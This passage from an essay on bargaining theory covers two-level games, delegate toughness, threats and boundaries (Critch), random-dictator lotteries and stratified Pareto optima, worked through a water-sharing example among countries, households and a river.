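| First parliament insists on 60 | 60 / 40 | 0 / 0 |

Each parliament would like to insist on 60 while the other stays flexible. If they decide at the same time, in one equilibrium each insists on 60 with probability one fifth. The talks then fail 4% of the time, and each country gets 48 units on average. Both would be slightly better off if neither parliament could set a minimum.

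Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this kind of negotiation a two-level game, because leaders bargain with both foreign governments and their own constituents. The deals that constituents would approve make up the leader's win-set. A small win-set helps a leader hold out for more, but it also makes the two sides' win-sets less likely to overlap. Putnam's examples include the years before the Falklands War, when Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that failed for domestic reasons.

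Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, challenges the theory with new archival evidence from the talks on Vietnam. The size of a win-set may also depend on who is negotiating. People often say that only Nixon could go to China, because voters trusted a known anti-communist not to concede too much. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines whether hawks also find it easier than doves to ratify arms control agreements, and accepts that there is an asymmetry between them. If voters do trust a hawk with more kinds of deal, agreement is easier, but the hawk's claim that voters won't allow a concession is weaker.

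### Making exaggerated demands unprofitable

A formal process that respects every group's stated minimum gives each group a reason to exaggerate. If Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan each say their families will accept no less than 40 units, their minimums total 160, but only 120 are available.

*Cooperative Oracles*, from a 2017 series of posts, formalises a response Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested. Each party has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. A party will accept less than it thinks it deserves if the other side also does slightly worse than the first party considers fair. The procedure then looks for a Pareto-optimal outcome among those in every party's fair set.

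Suppose each of the two countries thinks it should get 60 of the 100 units and the other should get 40. For every unit it falls short of 60, it insists that the other get a tenth of a unit less than 40. The best outcome that meets both conditions gives each country about 38 units and wastes the remaining 24, which is still much better than a breakdown.

Now suppose the second country thinks that 50 each is fair and applies the same penalty. If the first country agrees, both get 50. If it demands 60, it gets about 49 and the second country gets about 39. The first country therefore loses about one unit of water by demanding more, whereas Schelling's parliament gained 10.

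The penalty works only if the second country is willing to accept a loss itself. If it gave in to the demand, it would get 40 units and its neighbour 60. If it imposes the penalty instead, it gets about one unit less and its neighbour about 11 less. The second country's loss is small, but its government might still find it hard to explain at home why 12 units were wasted.

### Choosing a tough delegate

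A group can also get a better deal by sending someone who minds failure less than its members do. Suppose the first country's delegate thinks a breakdown would be no worse than getting 20 units, perhaps because she expects a wet year. If the bargain uses her view of the fallback, her country gets 60 units and the other gets 40. If both countries send delegates like her, each gets 50 again. In general, when a deal is possible,

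first country's water = 50 + ½ × (first delegate's fallback − second delegate's fallback)

A country gains half a unit of water for each extra unit of toughness in its delegate, so both countries have a reason to look for someone tougher. Once the two delegates' fallbacks add up to more than 100, no deal satisfies both, even though the people at home would prefer almost any deal to none.

*Delegation and Threat in bargaining* (Segendorff, 1996) models two principals, the people being represented, who each choose an agent to bargain for them. Both choose agents whose preferences differ from their own. When the agents can only negotiate, both principals do better than they would with no bargaining, but at least one does worse than if they had negotiated in person. When the agents can also decide what their own side will provide if the talks break down, the principals do worse than with less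 powerful agents, and may even do worse than with no bargaining.

That's a reason for a group to let its delegate negotiate but to keep control itself of what happens if the negotiation fails. It also suggests organisers should measure a group's fallback from its members' point of view, instead of asking the delegate.

Sending a tough delegate helps a group only when the others need its consent. If any two of three nations can make a deal without the third, the two with easygoing delegates can agree with each other, and the nation with the tough delegate may get nothing. A unanimity rule therefore gives groups more reason to send tough delegates.

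### Boundaries and threats

So far, each party's fallback has been fixed, but people can also make one another's fallback worse. Suppose Ana and Dan can share 120 units if they agree, and each has a well that provides 20 if they don't. The Nash solution gives them 60 each. Now Dan threatens to fill in Ana's well if the talks fail, which would take work worth 5 units to him. The fallbacks become 0 for Ana and 15 for Dan, and the Nash solution gives her 52.5 units and him 67.5. The threat gains Dan 7.5 units, though he hopes never to carry it out.

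John Nash returned to this problem in 1953 and let the parties choose their threats. Andrew Critch thinks bargaining theory still needs the concept of a boundary, meaning something that physically or mentally separates a living system from its surroundings. A person's skin, the walls of a home and a nation's borders could all count.

Critch argues that a fallback means little unless something protects it. People can walk away from a bad offer if they have somewhere safe to go, which for many is home. To find the disagreement point, one should therefore ask which protections exist before talks begin. If Ana's well lies inside a boundary that Dan may not cross without her consent, his threat doesn't count, and they get 60 units each.

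Critch presents this as a research idea, so it doesn't yet include a rule for finding the boundaries. Such a rule is needed for cases like a shared river, where Dan could dry up Ana's garden by damming the water on his own land, without ever entering hers. Someone has to decide whether he is using what lies inside his boundary or damaging what lies inside hers, because their fallbacks depend on the answer.

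Nested boundaries raise the question of whose consent is enough. Suppose Dan lays a pipe through Ana's garden with her village's consent but not hers. He has respected the village's boundary but crossed Ana's. If the village's consent is enough, the village can trade away her garden to benefit everyone else. If Dan needs the consent of everyone whose boundary he crosses, Ana is protected, but any household along the route can hold up the pipe and demand a high price.

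The home shows both the strength and the weakness of Critch's idea. A rule that outsiders must stay out gives Ana and Ben's household a secure fallback against Carla and Dan. But if Ben is violent, the same rule can leave Ana with nowhere safe to go, because he is already inside. The boundary around her body has to take priority over the one around the household. Easier divorce gives her a way out, though the evidence from Mexico suggests she may need protection while she uses it.

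The boundaries that groups claim can also overlap. Suppose two villages share 100 hectares of pasture and each claims 60, so that both claim the same 20. The disagreement point can't give both villages all they claim. One solution is that neither may use the disputed land without the other's consent. Each village then has 40 hectares to fall back on, and the Nash solution divides the disputed 20 equally, which gives them 50 each.

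This works even though the villages never agree where the boundary is, but it rewards exaggeration. If the second village claims 80 hectares instead of 60, the disputed area grows to 40. The first village now has only 20 undisputed hectares, while the second still has 40. Splitting the disputed land equally gives them 40 and 60 in total, so the second village gains 10 hectares by claiming 20 more. As with the wind farm's "local community", somebody has to rule out claims that nobody sincerely holds.

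### Letting a lottery decide

In the two-party code for the prototype that Turan and colleagues planned, the disagreement point is a lottery called random dictator, which picks one party at random and lets it decide alone. This means nobody has to investigate what would really happen if bargaining broke down. Each party has some chance of getting what it wants and can't improve that chance by making threats.

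But the lottery depends on who is listed as a party. If Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan each have a one-in-four chance of taking all 120 units, each expects 30. If one household replaces Ana and Ben on the list, there are three parties and each expects 40, so Ana and Ben expect only 20 each. The joint-bargaining paradox therefore recurs in the lottery, before any bargaining starts.

Giving the household a weight of 2 no longer solves the problem. The three parties already expect a total of 120 units from the lottery, so an agreement offers no gain for the weights to divide. Weights matter again if the parties dislike risk, but they still don't fully offset the lottery's effect on the household's share. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of the water it gets. With a fallback of zero, a weight of 2 would give the household its proper 60 units. With the random-dictator lottery as the fallback,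 the household gets only about 52.

The organisers have to change the lottery itself. If the household has a one-half chance of being picked because it contains two of the four people, it expects 60 units. When groups overlap, the organisers can split a person's membership between them. If Ben counts as half a member of the household and half a member of the cooperative, each group has a 37.5% chance and expects 45 units, while Dan has a 25% chance and expects 30.

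The lottery is also bad for a party that the others would happily ignore. In an earlier example, the river needed 40 units to survive, and its utility was 1 if it survived and 0 if it didn't. With a fallback of zero for everyone, the Nash solution let it survive with a probability of 0.6. Now suppose the river and the four people each have a one-in-five chance of deciding alone. A representative of the river would leave all the water in it, and each person would take everything. The river's fallback is then a 20% chance of survival, while each person expects 24 units. If p is the chance of survival under the agreement, the rule maximises

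(p − 0.2) × (6 − 10p)⁴

This is largest when p is 0.28. The lottery raises the river's fallback, but it raises the people's fallbacks so much that the river's chance of survival falls by more than half.

The random dictator also does not protect boundaries, because whoever wins the lottery can decide what happens to everybody, including whether Ana keeps her well. The organisers could limit the winner to options that leave the others' boundaries intact, but then they would have to identify those boundaries after all.

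### Parties who can only watch

Some parties have preferences but can't act. People who will be born in the next century are one example, and a river is another if it has preferences. *Cooperative Oracles* and a later post in the same series show how much trouble such a party can cause.

The example begins with two players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The first cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q. Their utilities are

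first player's utility = 2q − p

second player's utility = 2p − q

A player who cooperates loses 1 unit, and the other player gains 2. Each considers an outcome fair if the other gets no more than they do, so both accept only outcomes in which p equals q. The best of these for both is full cooperation, which gives each a net gain of 1 unit.

Now add a third player who has no choices to make and whose utility is minus the sum of the other two players' utilities. The three utilities always add up to zero, so no change can help one player without hurting another. Every outcome is therefore Pareto optimal, including the one in which nobody cooperates. The third player must also accept every outcome as fair, because the procedure requires each player to have some action they consider fair whatever the others do, and this player has no actions to choose from. The first two players still need p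 to equal q, but the rule no longer requires them to cooperate.

The proposed solution ranks the players by who depends on whom. The first two players depend only on each other for their utility, and the third depends on both, so the first two form a lower layer, or stratum, and the third is above them. A change counts as an improvement for a player if it makes that player better off, harms nobody that player depends on, and alters only the actions of that player and of those who depend on that player, directly or through others. When the first two players move from no cooperation to full cooperation, the third player's loss doesn't count against the change, because neither of them depends on the third. An outcome where no player has an improvement left is called a stratified Pareto optimum. Here the only one is full cooperation, which gives the first two players 1 each and the third −2.

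This seems right if the third player is a neighbour who hates to see others do well. But the river example has the same structure. Each person's utility is the water they take, and the river's utility is the water they leave, so the five utilities always add up to 120 and the river can gain a unit only if a person loses one. If the four people's utilities depend only on one another's actions, they form the lower layer and take all the water. The river's utility doesn't count even when the people are indifferent, because the river has no actions of its own and nobody else's utility depends on it.

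The ranking doesn't separate spite from need, because it is based only on who can affect whom. It would also put future generations above us in the order, which is a disadvantage to them because we would settle everything that matters to us first. They depend on what we do, but we don't depend on them unless we care what happens to them. If we do care, their welfare can enter through our own utilities, but only as much as we care.

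A tiny change to the game can also undo the ranking. In a discussion of the proposal, one reader imagined giving the third player only the power to decide which of the others receives an extra 0.0000000001 units of utility. The game can still be zero-sum, but now everyone depends on everyone else, so all three players belong to the same layer and the original problem returns. The author agreed that dependence shouldn't be all or nothing, but had no better definition.

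A stratified Pareto optimum may not exist if each player depends on an earlier one in a chain with no beginning, because there is no lowest layer to start from. The proposal includes a weaker condition that at least one outcome always meets. But in one example, an outcome in which every player gets zero meets it, even though they could all do better.

The ordinary Nash solution treats the powerless more generously, but only because it unrealistically assumes that everyone gets nothing if the talks fail. With that assumption and equal weights, it gave the river 24 units, as if the river could leave the four people with nothing by refusing a deal. But the people might take 30 units each if the talks failed. With that as the disagreement point, none of them will accept less than 30, and the river gets nothing. Appointing a legal guardian for the river doesn't change this unless the guardian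 can stop the people from taking the water.

A boundary could do more for a party that can't act. A newborn baby can't punish anyone who takes her water, but if other people must leave her a certain amount whether or not they reach a deal, she has a fallback without making threats. The same rule could keep 40 units in the river, but it would have to apply even if talks broke down. Otherwise, the four people could escape it by refusing to agree.
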